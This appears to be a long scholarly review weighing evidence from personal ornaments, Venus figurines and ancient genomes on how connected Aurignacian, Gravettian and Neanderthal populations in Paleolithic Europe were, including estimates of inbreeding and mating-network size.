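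White and Normand go too far when they say that their finds invalidate the case for stable regional variation across Europe. The 2006 study recorded whether a bead type was present at a site, not how common it was, so a change in proportions affects its results only if types appear or disappear. A change at one cave also cannot explain why the northern and southeastern blocs had nothing in common. White and Normand conclude more mildly that the finds "considerably" complicate the idea of ethnic groups that lasted more than 10,000 years. They do not reject regional differences altogether. The older Aurignacian layers at Isturitz and Brassempouy have similar dates but differ in how people made small blades, which White and Normand suspect reflects separate territories.

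### Replies, and two other tests

Vanhaeren and d'Errico had already addressed the problem of time in 2011. Aurignacian toolmakers followed two traditions, one of which usually came first. If beads had changed along with tools, sites in the same tool tradition should have had similar beads. But at Fumane, the Grotte du Renne in Burgundy and several other sites, the ornaments were more like those of neighboring sites with different tools than those of distant sites with the same tools. They also cited White's earlier report that the layers at Isturitz contained the same types of ornament.

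This is good evidence that region mattered as well as time. It does less to rule out the effect of fashions that changed within a single tool tradition, as they did at Isturitz. The 2025 study has stricter rules for assigning sites to a culture and gives more weight to radiocarbon dates. These changes should keep many misattributed sites out of the sample, but they cannot recover beads lost through coarse sieves, and the study still treats the roughly 8,000 years of the Aurignacian as one period.

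The availability of raw materials does not explain the pattern well. People at Brassempouy, Castanet in the Dordogne, and Isturitz mostly ate reindeer, horses and bovids. Yet in the early Aurignacian, people at Brassempouy and Castanet made no ornaments from these animals' teeth, and instead used teeth from animals they seldom ate. Isturitz is also near sources of talc, a soft stone that people at Brassempouy used for many of their basket-shaped beads. But most of the basket-shaped beads at Isturitz are ivory or bone, like those from the Dordogne. White and Normand are not certain how much talc was available in the western Pyrenees, so the beads are weaker evidence than the teeth.

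*Ornaments Reveal Resistance of North European Cultures to the Spread of Farming* reports a similar check for Europe's last foragers and first farmers. Many parts of Europe have amber, but amber ornaments from that period are absent outside the Baltic area, so people then, as in the Aurignacian, did not wear every material they could get.

Seasonal movement is harder to rule out. White and Normand found about 20 basket-shaped beads and fragments at Isturitz but only one unfinished piece and no waste, whereas Castanet has as many unfinished beads and scraps as finished ones. The animal remains suggest that people lived at Castanet in winter and at Isturitz and Brassempouy in summer. People may have made beads at winter camps in the north and lost them at summer camps more than 200 kilometers away. If so, one group could have left different collections at different sites, and some shared beads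 would reflect that group's travel instead of contact between groups. White and Normand call this model extremely fragile because the sites may not have been occupied at the same time.

### A local bead in the Swabian Jura

Some ornaments are distinctive enough to be stronger evidence of contact. Wolf and Conard (2015), in *Personal Ornaments of the Swabian Aurignacian*, describe at least 600 mammoth ivory beads from caves in the Swabian Jura, a range of hills in southwestern Germany. The most common form has two holes. One hole is enough to hang a bead, so people elsewhere had no particular need to come up with the second on their own.

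The beads come from Hohle Fels cave in the Ach Valley and Vogelherd cave in the Lone Valley, about 40 kilometers apart. People in both valleys made the same unusual object, which is good evidence that they learned from one another. Wolf and Conard interpret the beads as a sign of group identity. The form remained local, even though the Aurignacian inhabitants shared other habits with people across Europe. The beads can therefore indicate both close ties within a region and a boundary around it.

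People on either side of such a boundary may still have met. They may have known about each other's beads and chosen not to wear them because the beads belonged to another group. Derex and Boyd's prediction about markers of group identity also applies here, since neighboring groups with visibly different beads may have had different skills to exchange, and a better hunting technique could have spread between them even though their bead styles did not.

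Other beads suggest contact over longer distances. Excavators at Isturitz found six tiny tubes of bird bone with grooves cut around them, and White and Normand report identical beads from Les Cottés, some 400 kilometers to the north. But the beads at Les Cottés came from soil that earlier excavators had thrown out, and those at Isturitz probably, but not certainly, belong to a particular layer. The same problem affects Vogelherd, where excavators emptied the cave in 1931 and modern researchers recovered beads from the discarded sediment in front of it. Researchers can identify these beads by their form, but not the generation that lost them.

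Even careful excavation does not always settle the order of the layers. *The Early Aurignacian in Central Europe* argues that some layers at a Swabian cave contain objects that moved there from other layers. It also reports that d'Errico and João Zilhão rejected its account of one of the oldest horizons and disputed whether that horizon was intact.

### Ornaments attributed to Neanderthals

The evidence that Neanderthals wore ornaments comes from a few finds, and researchers disagree about most of them. Villa and Roebroeks accept that Neanderthals used eagle claws. Cut marks can show that somebody removed a claw from the foot, but wear from a cord is better evidence that somebody wore it. Since eagles were widespread, a claw is also weak evidence of long-distance contact.

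Shells could provide better evidence of contact. Vanhaeren and d'Errico describe finds from two Spanish sites that they date to about 50,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe. At Cueva de los Aviones, three shells have natural holes near the hinge, and a fourth has red pigment inside. At Cueva Antón, a piece of scallop has a hole of unknown origin and orange pigment on its outer face. The shell is naturally white outside and red inside, so someone may have coloured the outside to match the inside.

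The natural holes are the main weakness of these finds. Someone who wanted a pendant could have looked for shells that already had holes, but such shells are also common on beaches. The researchers argue that people selected the shells and applied the pigment, which makes some symbolic use likely but doesn't establish that anyone wore them. Cueva Antón is about 60 kilometers from the modern coast, so if the scallop was fresh, a Neanderthal either went that far or got it from someone else.

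The best-known case is the disputed Châtelperronian pendants from the Grotte du Renne at Arcy-sur-Cure. Some explanations hold that Neanderthals invented such ornaments, others that they copied them. D'Errico's 2011 summary adds that Neanderthals and modern humans may have influenced each other. Some suspect that the pendants slipped down from a later layer, and the cave does have Aurignacian ornaments that could have moved, including ivory rings and a pierced bear tooth.

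Dates from other sites help show whether Neanderthals could have copied the idea of pendants. Zilhão and d'Errico had argued that the earliest Aurignacian lacked ornaments, which left room for Neanderthals to have invented their own. White and Normand reply that the oldest Aurignacian layers at Isturitz contain pierced shells and a stone pendant, and they date these to well over 37,000 radiocarbon years ago, which is several thousand years older in calendar years. So early *Homo sapiens* in the region did have ornaments that Neanderthals could have copied, though this does not show that they did. Makers of both cultures also hung some teeth by cutting a groove around the root, but two groups could find such a simple solution independently. If Neanderthals did invent the pendants, they had their own tradition of wearing ornaments, which may have helped maintain ties between Neanderthal groups.

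The scarcity of Neanderthal ornaments does not show that Neanderthals had few contacts. The African record also has a long gap in ornaments after the early shell beads, and *Homo sapiens* presumably still had social contacts during that time.

Archaeologists also need to apply the same standard to different finds. Vanhaeren and d'Errico interpret the few standardized types of early African bead, including ostrich-eggshell beads, mainly as objects of exchange, but the many European types as markers of identity. Both interpretations are reasonable, but together they mean that similar beads and varied beads can both count as evidence of a rich social life. Few Neanderthal finds could then count against the idea that Neanderthals also had a rich social life.

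### What a fair comparison would need

As with stone, the best comparison would be between late Neanderthal and early *Homo sapiens* layers in the same cave. Researchers would need to sieve both through the same fine mesh and report the number of ornaments relative to sediment volume and length of occupation. Otherwise, a larger or longer-lived camp would make its occupants seem better connected. Researchers would also need to date individual ornaments where possible, since a small bead can move between layers more easily than a large tool.

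They should then apply the same tests to every shell, including checking it under a microscope for cord wear and using a strontium test to see whether it was a fossil. If a shell shows no sign of human use, they should not classify it as an ornament or dismiss it based on whether it came from an Aurignacian or a Neanderthal layer.

Fumane is a promising place to try this. It has Aurignacian shells, and in 2013 Peresani and colleagues described a fossil seashell with ochre on it from a Neanderthal layer there. If the first *Homo sapiens* at the site used fresh shells from the coast while Neanderthals used only fossils from nearby, that would support the view that *Homo sapiens* had a wider reach. If most of the Aurignacian shells were also local fossils, the two populations would differ in how many shells they wore, but not necessarily in how far their contacts extended.

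## Whether the Gravettian was one connected culture from France to Russia

The Gravettian takes its name from La Gravette, a site in the Dordogne, but archaeologists apply it to finds as far east as the Russian Plain, nearly 3,000 kilometers away. If the people who left these finds were all in touch, their network was several times wider than the one proposed to explain the French stone at Peña Capón. It would also have arisen only after the Neanderthals were gone, so it could not have helped *Homo sapiens* outlast them.

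### What the finds have in common

The typical Gravettian weapon tip is a narrow stone point with one edge blunted by steep chipping, which archaeologists call backing. Gravettian people also made small female figures, known as Venus figurines, in France, Italy, central Europe and Russia. Many have large breasts and hips, a faceless head, and legs that taper to nothing. Archaeology's *Europe’s Prehistoric Jewelry Reflects Nine Possible Cultures* (2024) reports that similarities in figurines and spear points had led researchers to see the Gravettian as a single culture.

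Burials are another shared feature. Baker, Rigaud and colleagues, in *Cro-Magnon personal ornaments revisited*, describe the Gravettian as the first period in which people widely buried their dead with elaborate ornaments and other goods. At Cro-Magnon, a rock-shelter in the Dordogne, the dead lay among hundreds of ornaments, mostly seashells, which they had worn in life. People followed similar customs as far east as Sunghir in Russia.

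Some ornaments were also widespread. d'Errico and colleagues found that drop-shaped ivory pendants, stone pendants and tubular bone beads occur in different parts of Europe with no clear geographic pattern. These ornaments had to be carved from scratch, so they are better evidence of shared ideas than pierced fox teeth.

### Figurines as a common code

In the 1980s, the archaeologist Clive Gamble argued that the figurines belonged to a network of alliances. As the climate grew colder, groups lived farther apart and depended more on people they seldom met. A figure that both sides recognized could have helped near-strangers establish that they followed the same rules and could expect help from each other. This applies the insurance argument to art, and would explain why the figures share details with no practical use.

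The figures vary more than this suggests. Books tend to illustrate the same few examples, but others are slim, wear clothing or have carved faces. They also differ in where people could have seen them. *Gravettian cranial morphology and human group affinities during the European Upper Palaeolithic* (Mounier, Heuzé and colleagues, 2020) lists French examples in ivory from Brassempouy and Lespugue, in soft stone from Tursac and Sireuil, on fallen rocks at Laussel and on a cave wall at Cussac. People could carry an ivory figure between camps, but only those who came to the cave could have seen the one at Cussac.

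Dating is a bigger problem. The Sireuil figure has no archaeological context, and the Lespugue figure has no precise date. Archaeologists have assigned some pieces like these to the Gravettian because they look like other Gravettian figures, so the resemblance cannot also be evidence that people in distant places were making the same things at the same time.

### Regional traditions under one name

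The Gravettian looks unified partly because archaeologists group its sites under one name. If they use backed points to decide which sites are Gravettian, the sites they include will naturally have backed points in common.

Cro-Magnon shows how much these labels can change. After its discovery in 1868, different excavators dated the burials to after the Magdalenian, to just before the Solutrean and to the Aurignacian, a range of many thousands of years. The current Gravettian label rests on the style of two engraved bones, a type of small stone point and a radiocarbon date from one shell. The label is probably right, but modern archaeologists chose which kinds of objects define the culture.

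Mounier and colleagues cite a description of the Gravettian as a "patchwork" of toolmaking traditions. In southwestern France, archaeologists distinguish early, middle, late and final phases, with different points and ways of making blades. People there also deliberately mixed the remains of several individuals, a custom unknown elsewhere in the Gravettian. The regional traditions often resemble each other, but only at certain times. Since the Gravettian lasted about 10,000 years, a map of all its sites can make groups look like neighbors when they lived thousands of years apart.

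### Groups of ornaments

The most detailed test of Gravettian unity is Baker, Rigaud and colleagues' *Evidence from personal ornaments suggest nine distinct cultural groups* (2024). They recorded which of 134 ornament types occurred at each of 112 sites, according to World Archaeology's *Identifying cultural groups in Gravettian Europe* (2024). They measured the cultural distance between two sites as 1 minus their Jaccard similarity, so sites with no ornament types in common have a distance of 1.

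The researchers applied seriation, the method Vanhaeren and d'Errico had used for Aurignacian beads, to settlements and burials separately, and found six groups of settlements and three of burials. Adding these together to get the often-repeated total of nine cultures may therefore count the same people twice in regions with both kinds of site.

Some of the differences look like matters of taste. People in the west favored red deer canines and people in the east favored fox canines, although both animals lived throughout Europe. Eastern groups also preferred white materials such as ivory, while people south of the Alps preferred colorful stones and shells.

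| | Settlements | Burials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 6 | 3 |
| Variation in ornaments that the groups explain | 14% | 53% |
| How distinct the groups are (0 = not at all, 1 = perfectly) | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Highest score from a clustering algorithm | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The burial groups are nearly as distinct as any an algorithm could find. The settlement groups are much less distinct, since an algorithm found a division that scored more than twice as high.

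Even the burial result needs caution, because the researchers used the ornaments to form the groups and then tested whether ornaments differed between them, which guaranteed some difference. The published statistics also imply that the burial test had only 25 cases. IFLScience's *Nine distinct cultures of ice age Europe revealed* reports that the burials in eastern Europe all come from the earlier part of the Gravettian, so differences between eastern and Italian burials may partly reflect changes in fashion over time.

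Among settlements, date seems to matter less than region. For sites assigned to an early, middle or late phase, phase explained 5.5% of the variation in ornaments and regional group explained 15%. The comparison is biased toward region, because the researchers defined the groups by the ornaments themselves but the phases by other evidence. Each phase also lasts around 3,000 years, so fashions could have changed within a single phase.

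Burials may also exaggerate the boundaries between groups. Some ornaments occur only in graves, the study's lead author, Jack Baker, said in SYFY WIRE's *Unraveling ancient human cultures from the jewelry they wore*. World Archaeology suggests that people may have marked their identity more clearly in burials than in daily life. If so, groups that buried their dead differently could still have visited each other, traded and hunted together.

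### How far distance explains the groups

To find out whether distance alone could explain the pattern, Baker's team simulated 111 sites belonging to three groups, with up to four ornament types at each site. They then calculated a score for how closely differences in ornaments followed distance on the map:

- The score was close to zero if either the ornaments or the locations of the groups were random.
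- It was 0.13 if each group had its own region and preferred ornaments, but with some overlap between groups.
- It was 0.35 if the groups shared neither territory nor ornaments.

The real settlements scored about as high as the simulated overlapping groups, and the real burials about as high as the simulated separate ones. The researchers concluded that distance was not the main cause of the pattern. However, they never simulated the explanation they wanted to reject, that people copied their neighbors without belonging to any group. They conceded that distance alone could in theory produce a score as high as the burials', but argued against this because the burial groups differ in date. Those differences in date could also explain the pattern without cultural boundaries, since fashions can change over time within a single people.

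In 2025, d'Errico's team reviewed which sites were securely Gravettian, removing 9 burials and 8 settlements and adding 3 burials and 30 settlements. In the new data, the correlation between distance and difference in ornaments was only 0.05, though unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). A network linking similar sites had three main clusters: one in northwestern Europe and Iberia, one of mostly Italian burials, and one in central and eastern Europe. The contrast between east and west therefore looks more secure than the exact number of groups.

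Gravettian sites linked by similar ornaments lay 1,504 kilometers apart on average, compared with 988 in the Aurignacian. Together with the earlier finding that Gravettian ornaments resembled each other up to about 1,000 kilometers apart, this suggests broad, overlapping regions, each covering perhaps a third of the distance from France to the Russian Plain. Wider contact may also have reduced variety. Gravettian settlements have four ornament types on average, compared with seven for Aurignacian ones. D'Errico and colleagues note that some models predict this lower variety in highly connected populations. But if the richest Aurignacian sites were gathering places, that would explain the higher Aurignacian average without any change in contact.

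### Two populations with Gravettian tools

Ancient DNA can test whether the people who shared these things were a single population. *Palaeogenomics of Upper Palaeolithic to Neolithic European hunter-gatherers* (Posth, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 356 genomes, including new data for 116 of them, and found two distinct groups among people buried with Gravettian material. The Fournol group, named after a French site, lived in France and Spain, while the Věstonice group, named after Dolní Věstonice in Czechia, lived in central Europe and Italy.

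The researchers identified the groups partly with a measure called an f4-statistic. At each of many positions in the genome, let *f* be the frequency of a genetic variant in the Fournol individual, *v* its frequency in the Věstonice group, *t* its frequency in the person being tested and *m* its frequency in the Mbuti, a central African people who serve as an outside reference. The statistic is then:

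f4 = average of (m − f)(v − t)

The result is positive if the tested person shares more variants with Fournol than the Věstonice group does, and near zero if not. Swapping *f* and *v* tests for extra similarity to Věstonice. Western individuals were closer to Fournol, while central and southern ones were closer to Věstonice. Six people from Goyet in Belgium, who lived about 27,000 years ago, had extra similarity to both, which indicates mixed ancestry.

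The Fournol group was closely related to people who had lived in Belgium during the Aurignacian, around 35,000 years ago, so people in the west seem to have taken up Gravettian habits without being replaced by newcomers. According to Mounier and colleagues, the tools in Belgium, the Pyrenees and northern Spain also do not suggest that a new culture simply displaced the old one. The Věstonice group was a mixture of an eastern population and one related to the Fournol group, so the two groups had some ancestors in common.

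Burial customs differed as well. The western individuals whom Posth and colleagues sampled all came from caves, and some of their bones had marks made by people. The other sampled individuals were often buried with ornaments, grave goods and ochre, a red pigment. But the western site of Cro-Magnon also has ornaments and ochre-stained bones, and the study did not sample the people buried there. If they also had Fournol ancestry, the contrast in customs is less clear.

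Skulls had suggested a more uniform population. Mounier and colleagues compared four Gravettian skulls from southwestern France with seven from Moravia, in Czechia, and found no significant difference in shape. With so few skulls, a modest difference would be easy to miss. They also could not distinguish the Gravettian skulls from earlier Upper Paleolithic ones, so the similarity may come from shared ancestors rather than Gravettian contacts.

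### Ideas that traveled with or without people

If groups shared a style but not ancestry, people learned from outsiders. Some people may still have migrated, because a few migrants can teach a whole region while leaving little trace in its DNA.

There is now some evidence for such migrants. Gelabert, Sawyer and colleagues (2026), in *Early Gravettian genomic data from Western Europe reveal population movements*, sequenced the genome of a woman who lived at Isturitz, in the western Pyrenees, about 30,000 years ago. Most of her ancestry resembled that of the Fournol group, but some was related to the Věstonice group. An individual of similar age from Ormesson, in northern France, also showed a sign of eastern ancestry. The researchers estimate that the populations mixed between about 32,450 and 31,600 years ago, early in the western Gravettian. This estimate uses only the Isturitz genome and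 assumes the mixing happened all at once.

They also consider whether the eastern-looking ancestry was already in western Europe before the Gravettian, but think this less likely because Aurignacian people in Belgium and later individuals in the southwest lacked it. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since nobody has yet sequenced an Aurignacian genome from the southwest. If newcomers did bring Gravettian ideas, those ideas lasted much longer in the region than any detectable trace of the newcomers' ancestry.

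Genetic and ornament groups also do not match. Two people from Paglicci and Ostuni in southern Italy belong to the same genetic group as those from Dolní Věstonice, yet southern Italian burials form a different ornament group from eastern ones. ScienceAlert reports that elsewhere, people of different ancestry wore similar ornaments. This probably happened in France and Belgium, given the mixed ancestry at Goyet. Three of the ornament groups come from areas with little genetic data, so the number of mismatches could still change.

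### Which similarities need regular contact

Even a style found across the whole continent could have spread just once, from neighbor to neighbor, without anyone in France knowing of people in Russia. Suppose an idea moves 200 kilometers, about the greatest distance between hxaro partners, once every 25 years. It would cover the 2,900 kilometers from the Dordogne to Kostenki, a group of sites on the River Don, in 15 steps, or about 375 years. The Gravettian lasted more than 25 times as long.

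Backed points are the weakest evidence of continuing contact. Blunting one edge makes a stone easier to fix to a shaft, and hunters in many parts of the world discovered this. Open, cold country with similar herds would also have encouraged people in central Europe and Russia to make similar weapons.

Two Gravettian groups could both have worn pierced teeth and common shells because their Aurignacian ancestors did, even if the groups had no contact with each other. d'Errico and colleagues found that 76% of the ornament types present at five or more sites occur in both the Aurignacian and the Gravettian, and that a site's culture explains only 1% of the variation in ornaments. Burial with ochre is also too simple and too old a custom to show that two groups were in touch.

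The figurines and the drop-shaped pendants are better evidence, because people in separate places are unlikely to invent the same combination of details. They suggest that ideas crossed the continent at least once. To show regular contact, archaeologists would need to find details changing in the same way at the same time in distant regions, since the styles of isolated groups should gradually diverge even if they had a common origin. The seashells at Cro-Magnon are more direct evidence of links within a region. They came from the Atlantic and possibly the Mediterranean, though *Cro-Magnon personal ornaments revisited* leaves open whether people obtained them by exchange or on seasonal journeys.

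On present evidence, the Gravettian looks more like a chain of regional networks than one connected culture. People in neighboring regions exchanged ideas and sometimes partners, probably more in some centuries than in others, but those at the two ends may have had no contact.

### What finer dating would settle

The Cro-Magnon burials are dated only to between about 32,700 and 31,300 years ago, so they could have taken place before, during or after the mixing of eastern and western populations that Gelabert and colleagues propose. More dates, and DNA from the skeletons if any survives, could show whether this eastern-looking burial practice arrived with eastern ancestry.

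Dating ivory figurines directly would help test Gamble's argument. If people made similar figures in France and Russia within the same few centuries, and made more of them as the climate worsened, a common code would be plausible. If the figures appear first in one region and reach others over thousands of years, a slow spread would explain them better. Dating individual ornaments could show whether groups with different tastes lived at the same time.

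Genomes are even scarcer than dates. Researchers have data from around 25 Gravettian individuals, or about one for every 400 years. Sediment could fill some of the gaps. Gelabert and colleagues recovered human DNA from soil at El Mirón, a Spanish cave, in a layer without human bones, and they suggest testing sediment from the Aurignacian layers at Isturitz next. If those layers contain eastern-looking ancestry, it was there before the Gravettian began, which would remove the main evidence that migrants brought the new culture to the region.

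## What ancient genomes say about mating networks

People buried with Gravettian objects belonged to two genetic groups, so people who shared a style did not always share ancestry. Genomes can also show how many potential partners a person's parents had to choose from. This is unusually direct evidence of contact between groups, because a child's parents must have met. By this measure, the Neanderthals of the Altai mountains lived in small groups with few outside partners. The later Neanderthals of Europe, whom *Homo sapiens* replaced, look less isolated. Some of the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe look hardly better connected than these later Neanderthals.

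### How a genome shows that someone's parents were related

A person has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. Positions where the two copies differ are called heterozygous. If the parents share a recent ancestor, both may pass on the same piece of that ancestor's DNA, and the child's two copies then match along the whole piece. These matching stretches are called runs of homozygosity.

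The more closely related the parents are, the more the child's two copies of the genome match. For each ancestor the parents share, the expected match is (1/2)ⁿ of the genome. Here n is the number of people on the path through the family tree from one parent up to that ancestor and down to the other parent, including both parents.

- Half-siblings share one parent. The path has three people, so 1/8 of their child's genome should match, or 12.5%.
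- First cousins share two grandparents. Each path has five people, which gives 2 × 1/32, or about 6%.
- Second cousins share two great-grandparents. Each path has seven people, which gives 2 × 1/128, or about 1.6%.

The length of the runs roughly indicates how long ago the shared ancestors lived, because chromosomes reshuffle in every generation and long pieces break up. Geneticists measure the pieces in centimorgans (cM), and a piece 1 cM long has about a 1% chance of breaking in one generation. Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals*, treat runs longer than 10 cM as a sign of a common ancestor around ten generations back. Runs of 2.5 to 10 cM reflect the size of the population some 10 to 40 generations back, or up to about 1,200 years.

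The number of heterozygous positions across the whole genome reflects a much longer period than long runs of homozygosity do. If a population has only recently become small, its members can have long runs of homozygosity and still have many heterozygous positions elsewhere in their genomes.

### Why group size, effective size and contact are different things

Long runs do not have to come from marriages between close relatives. In a small population, everyone is distantly related to everyone else in several ways. If people in a closed population of effective size N choose partners at random, the expected matching share of the genome after t generations is:

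1 − (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

After 40 generations, the share reaches 33% with N = 50 and about 6% with N = 300, even if nobody deliberately marries a cousin.

Newcomers slow this process or stop it. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out what happens in a large network of groups that exchange members. If M newcomers have children in a group in each generation, the matching share settles at about:

1/(1 + 4M)

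One newcomer per generation holds inbreeding at 20%, and four hold it at about 6%. Group size does not appear in the formula. Small groups lose genetic variety faster, but each newcomer makes up a larger part of a small group, and the two effects cancel. A band of 25 that takes in four newcomers per generation can be less inbred than a closed group of 100, which would reach 18% after 40 generations.

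Measured figures should be lower than these, because both formulas include pieces of DNA too short for researchers to recognize as runs. But the formulas show that researchers can't infer the size of a band directly from one genome, because the same runs could come from a fairly large group that kept to itself or a small one with a few outside partners.

### Four people from Sunghir

About 34,000 years ago, foragers at Sunghir in Russia buried an adult man in one grave and two boys, head to head, in another. They covered the bodies in ochre and left ivory beads, spears and fox teeth with them. Another adult's thighbone, hollowed out and filled with ochre, lay beside one of the boys. The skeletons shared unusual features, and one of the boys may have had a congenital disorder, so researchers had suspected inbreeding.

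In *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers* (2017), Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues sequenced DNA from all four people and found that no two were as closely related as first cousins. This surprised them, because the boys and the person the thighbone came from had identical mitochondrial DNA and the same paternal lineage. In an isolated band of 25, most people would be cousins or closer relatives.

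The runs of homozygosity fit an effective population of about 200 in which people avoided close relatives. When the researchers compared DNA between individuals, two of the three pairs they could test gave an estimate of about 500. One would expect this difference if people found most of their partners in nearby bands but some farther away. Sikora and colleagues infer that bands regularly exchanged partners in such a network, much as recent foragers do. If a band of 25 had about ten people of childbearing age, 200 parents would require some 20 bands, or about 500 people.

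Four people from one site are a small sample, and only the two boys certainly lived at the same time. The adults may have belonged to other groups, which would make it less surprising that they were not close kin. Sikora and colleagues also warned that the inbred Altai Neanderthal they used for comparison might be an outlier. Like the Gravettian finds, the burials at Sunghir date from some 6,000 years after the last Neanderthals.

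### The small population of Ranis and Zlatý kůň

Two older sites, the cave site of Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň about 230 kilometers away in Czechia, allow a fairer comparison because *Homo sapiens* lived at both around 45,000 years ago, while Neanderthals were still in Europe. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) identified six people from Ranis, including a mother and her young daughter. The woman from Zlatý kůň was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them, about as close as a second cousin.

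Finding kin 230 kilometers apart is evidence that people moved over a greater distance than that between the farthest hxaro partners, but it does not prove that there was a network of groups. A single small population could have moved between the two places, since the woman from Zlatý kůň and one of the Ranis men probably lived about three generations apart, and the finds at Ranis suggest short stays.

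The population was small. Runs of homozygosity in the Ranis genomes indicate an effective size of about 300 over the previous 50 generations, and DNA shared between the best Ranis genome and the one from Zlatý kůň indicates about 160 over the previous 15. Yet both genomes had 7 to 8 heterozygous positions in every 10,000, as many as other *Homo sapiens* outside Africa. Sümer and colleagues conclude that the population had shrunk again on its way into Europe, too recently to have lost much of its older genetic diversity. Its small size may already have harmed it, however. The man from Ranis had two identical copies of three out of five immune-system genes that usually vary a great deal, and the researchers note that a small population may adapt less well to disease.

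Sümer and colleagues describe the Ranis and Zlatý kůň population as isolated, while Sikora and colleagues describe Sunghir as part of a wider mating network. The effective population sizes overlap, at 160 to 300 for the first and 200 to 500 for the second. The main difference is that the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes show some recent inbreeding, whereas the Sunghir genomes do not.

The population also left no known descendants, as *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* had already found for Zlatý kůň alone. A later study of two individuals from Crimea reported a trace of this ancestry, but Sümer's team could not reproduce the result with better data. The populations of two other early *Homo sapiens* individuals, from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia and Oase in Romania, apparently left no descendants either. Being *Homo sapiens* therefore did not guarantee a wide network or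 survival. This fits the network explanation if the groups that lasted were better connected than those that disappeared, but too few genomes exist to test that.

### Inbreeding in the Altai

The evidence for isolated Neanderthals comes mostly from the Altai, at the eastern edge of their known range. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) reports the genome of Denisova 17, a male who lived in Denisova Cave about 110,000 years ago. He had only 1.2 heterozygous positions in every 10,000, against 6 to 8 in the early modern humans used for comparison. Runs of homozygosity longer than 2.5 cM covered 24% of his genome.

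| Individual | Approximate age (years) | Genome in runs over 2.5 cM | Genome in runs over 4 cM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denisova 17, Neanderthal, Altai | 110,000 | 24% | – |
| Denisova 5, Neanderthal, Altai | 120,000 | 20% | – |
| Chagyrskaya 8, Neanderthal, Altai | 80,000 | 20% | – |
| Vindija 33.19, Neanderthal, Croatia | 50,000 | 14% | 7.0% |
| Three early modern humans | 45,000 to 7,000 | 1–6% | 3.7% (Ust'-Ishim only) |
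| *Homo sapiens*, Ranis | 45,000 | – | 5.2% |
| *Homo sapiens*, Zlatý kůň | 45,000 | – | 7.2% |

The two columns come from different studies and cannot be compared. In the first, every Neanderthal is well above every early modern human. But only one of these humans, the man from Ust'-Ishim, lived in the Paleolithic while Neanderthals were still around. The other two, a forager from Luxembourg and a farmer from Germany, lived some 30,000 years after the last Neanderthals. The second column includes *Homo sapiens* who lived in Europe before Neanderthals disappeared, and there the Neanderthal from Vindija falls between Ranis and Zlatý kůň.

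Massilani and colleagues then simulated networks of groups, varying the size and number of groups and how often people moved between them. The Altai genomes fitted groups of fewer than 50 people under realistic rates of movement, while those from Vindija and Ust'-Ishim fitted larger groups. This agrees with the estimate of fewer than 60 people for the ancestors of Chagyrskaya 8 in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from Chagyrskaya Cave* (Mafessoni, Grote and colleagues, 2020).

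Small, separate groups also become genetically different from each other more quickly, because chance has a greater effect in them. Geneticists measure this difference with the fixation index, F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations. It was 0.30 between the older Altai Neanderthals and those of western Europe. It was slightly lower, 0.27, between the Mbuti of central Africa and the Papuan Highlanders of New Guinea, even though their ancestors had spent two to four times as long apart.

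Early Denisovans, another ancient human population, lived in small groups in the Altai, as Neanderthals there did. Massilani and colleagues suggest that the environment may not have supported larger groups. If they are right, the small size of the Neanderthal groups reflects conditions in the Altai more than how Neanderthals lived in general.

### A community that exchanged women

One inbred genome could belong to someone with an unusual family. Skov and colleagues were able to check this at Chagyrskaya Cave, which preserved DNA from 11 Neanderthals. The 11 included a father and his adolescent daughter, and two more distant relatives, so at least some of them lived at the same time. The sediments date to between 59,000 and 51,000 years ago, later than the DNA-based estimate for Chagyrskaya 8 in the table.

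All eight people with enough DNA for the test had extensive runs of homozygosity, with long runs alone covering up to 15% of the genome. The community must have been small, because if only a few couples had been close relatives, most of the other people should have had far less homozygosity. The overall level was similar to that of mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20.

The community still had contact with outsiders. Men pass their Y chromosome to their sons, and women pass mitochondrial DNA to their children. The men's Y chromosomes traced back to a common ancestor about 450 years earlier on average, while the group's mitochondrial DNA went back about 4,350 years. Of the explanations Skov and colleagues simulated, the best fit was a community of 20 in which 60 to 100% of the women came from elsewhere. A community of 300 in which a few men fathered most of the children fitted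 only slightly worse, but the runs of homozygosity make the small community more likely.

The women who moved to Chagyrskaya probably came from a few neighboring communities that were small and related to it, which would explain the inbreeding there. One person from Okladnikov, a nearby cave, had exactly the same mitochondrial DNA as a boy from Chagyrskaya, which suggests some connection between them. In a community of 20 with ten women, at least six would have come from elsewhere. Wright's formula predicts very low inbreeding with that many newcomers, but it assumes that they come from a large network.

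This matters for the network explanation because these Neanderthals had regular contact with neighbors but still were not part of a large population. Partners who lived so close would have been little help in a bad year and would seldom have brought new ideas.

### Thorin's long separation

The best evidence for isolation in Europe comes from Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin in southern France who lived about 50,000 years ago. In *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* (2024), Ludovic Slimak and colleagues analysed his genome and reported that his lineage had separated from those of other known late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago, with no sign of later mixing.

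The anthropologist John Hawks thinks this conclusion is wrong. In *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*, he argues that two lineages can be 50,000 years apart without having lived side by side throughout, because populations expand, shrink and replace each other. The Neanderthal from Vindija was more closely related to one from Chagyrskaya, nearly 6,000 kilometers away, than to Thorin, about 1,000 kilometers away. Hawks suspects that the ancestors of the Vindija Neanderthals had spread from the east and reached western Europe fairly late. He also notes that Thorin was much less inbred than the older Altai Neanderthals, with about 100 million DNA letters in long runs compared with more than 300 million in Denisova 5. Some recent societies in which cousins often marry have levels similar to Thorin's.

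Hawks is right that a deep split does not show that two groups were neighbors for a long time. His account of where the other Neanderthals came from is less secure. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces the spread of the main late lineage to southwestern France, which would put its source much closer to Thorin's home than Hawks does. If so, two groups in the same country may have avoided each other for a long time.

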